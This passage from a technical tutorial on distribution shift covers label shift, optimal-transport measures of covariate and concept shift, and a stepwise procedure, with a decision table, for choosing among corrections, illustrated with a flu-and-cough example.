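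Class frequencies can also change by different amounts in different groups. For example, flu may become rarer among children but not among adults, while the share of flu patients who cough stays the same within each age group. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) analyses joint changes in the label and a subset of the features. Target inputs are enough to identify such a shift if the remaining features' source distributions for the different classes are linearly independent. In the example, coughing would have to be informative about flu within each age group.

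*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) presents a related method, the Conditional Probability Shift Model. In one experiment on diagnosing the lung disease COPD, it scored 0.80, compared with at most 0.63 for the other corrections and 0.51 without correction. The method from the 2022 paper did better in some settings.

### Measuring covariate and concept shift

With labels from both the source and the target, one can try to measure each kind of shift directly. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from the problem that earlier definitions leave the average change in P(Y|X) undefined if some target inputs never occur in the source, because those inputs have no source P(Y|X) to compare with.

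They solve this by pairing source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, a procedure known as optimal transport. A small extra term makes the pairing unique. The minimised total is their measure of covariate shift, and the average difference between the label distributions at the two ends of a pair is their measure of concept shift. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also contains both measures. If the loss and the model's predictions change at a limited rate, the difference between source and target error is at most a weighted sum of the two measures. The method applies to regression as well as classification, but estimating the concept shift requires labelled target data.

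This measure of concept shift can be positive even when P(Y|X) has not changed, because the two inputs in a pair can differ. Suppose the distance between coughing and not coughing is 1, and ignore the small extra term. In the original covariate-shift target, the share of coughers rises from 20% to 50%, so 30% of the pairs join a source patient without a cough to a target patient with one. Their chances of flu are 0.1 and 0.6, which gives a concept shift of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The measure is also 0.15 for the label-shift target and 0.14 for the conditional-shift target, so it doesn't identify the kind of shift, though it can help bound the target error.

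DISDE avoids this problem by comparing only shared inputs, which usually makes it the better guide to a remedy.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Ask how the labels arise. Before anyone collects target labels, this is the main evidence about which factor stays fixed. Inputs that cause the label point to covariate shift, and a label that causes the inputs points to label shift, as *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) also assumes. The way people collected the data can overrule either guess. If the input fully determines the label, so that both assumptions can hold, *Dive into Deep Learning* favours label-shift methods, because class frequencies are simpler to work with than images.

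2. Check the overlap. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and calculate the effective sample size that importance weights would leave. If the classifier separates the two almost perfectly, weighting and DISDE are unreliable. Look at which features it uses before giving up on the source data, because they may be irrelevant to the label, like the coloured backgrounds behind the digits. If the two differ in features that matter, the remaining options are a model that extrapolates well, perhaps through pretraining, or new data.

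3. Label a small target sample. Some of it should be random, to estimate the target error and the class frequencies. With 200 random labels and an error rate of 25%, the 95% margin is about six points. Spend the other labels on cases where the candidate models disagree, since only those affect which model is better. The two flu rules disagree only about coughers, and finding 30 coughers in a random sample would mean labelling about 240 patients at the clinic. Keep some labels aside for the final comparison.

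4. Decompose the loss. Use DISDE to separate the effect of the inputs from that of P(Y|X). Since label shift affects both parts, also check the error rates within each class. If "cough means flu" still detects 60% of flu cases and gives false alarms for 10% of other patients, label shift is plausible. In the conditional-shift target, these rates are 27% and 18%.

5. Choose the method that fits the findings, and test it against plain ERM on the labels set aside.

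| Finding | Choice | Reason | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate beats the source model on the target sample | Plain ERM | Lower accuracy without regret leaves nothing to gain by switching | Another candidate wins by more than the margin of error |
| The relation is fixed, but the model fits badly where target inputs are common | A richer model | It can fit those inputs without sacrificing others | The source has too few examples there to determine the fit |
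| The same, but the model has to stay simple | Importance weights | They direct a limited model towards the target | The effective sample size is too small |
| Class frequencies differ, but error rates within each class do not | A threshold correction | It adjusts the decisions without retraining | Error rates within the classes have changed |
| Errors are concentrated in a known group that is rare in training | Group balancing | The model has learned too little from the exceptions | The group has no training examples |
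| A feature's relation to the label varies between environments and may reverse | Invariance | Pooled ERM would rely on that feature | Pooled ERM does better on the target, or there are too few environments |
| The relation varies, and a description of the environment predicts how | Domain information | No single prediction suits every environment | The gain disappears in environments absent from training |
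| The relation has changed and no recorded variable explains it, or overlap is missing where it matters | New data | The source cannot show what the new relation is | A newly recorded variable makes the relation stable again |

New data can mean a missing variable or more target labels. If there are too few target labels to train a model on them alone, Ben-David and colleagues suggest minimising

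α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples),

with α between 0 and 1. A higher α relies more on the relevant but small target sample. The best value depends on the two sample sizes and on how far apart the distributions are. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values did better than using only source data, only target data, or weighting every example equally.

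It is best to test only the few methods that the first four steps support. With eight candidates and 200 random target labels, each measured error could be off by up to 12 points, according to the formula for ε in the basic ERM guarantee. With 2,000 labels, it could still be off by up to 3.8 points, which is more than most of the specialised methods gained over well-tuned ERM on the image benchmarks.
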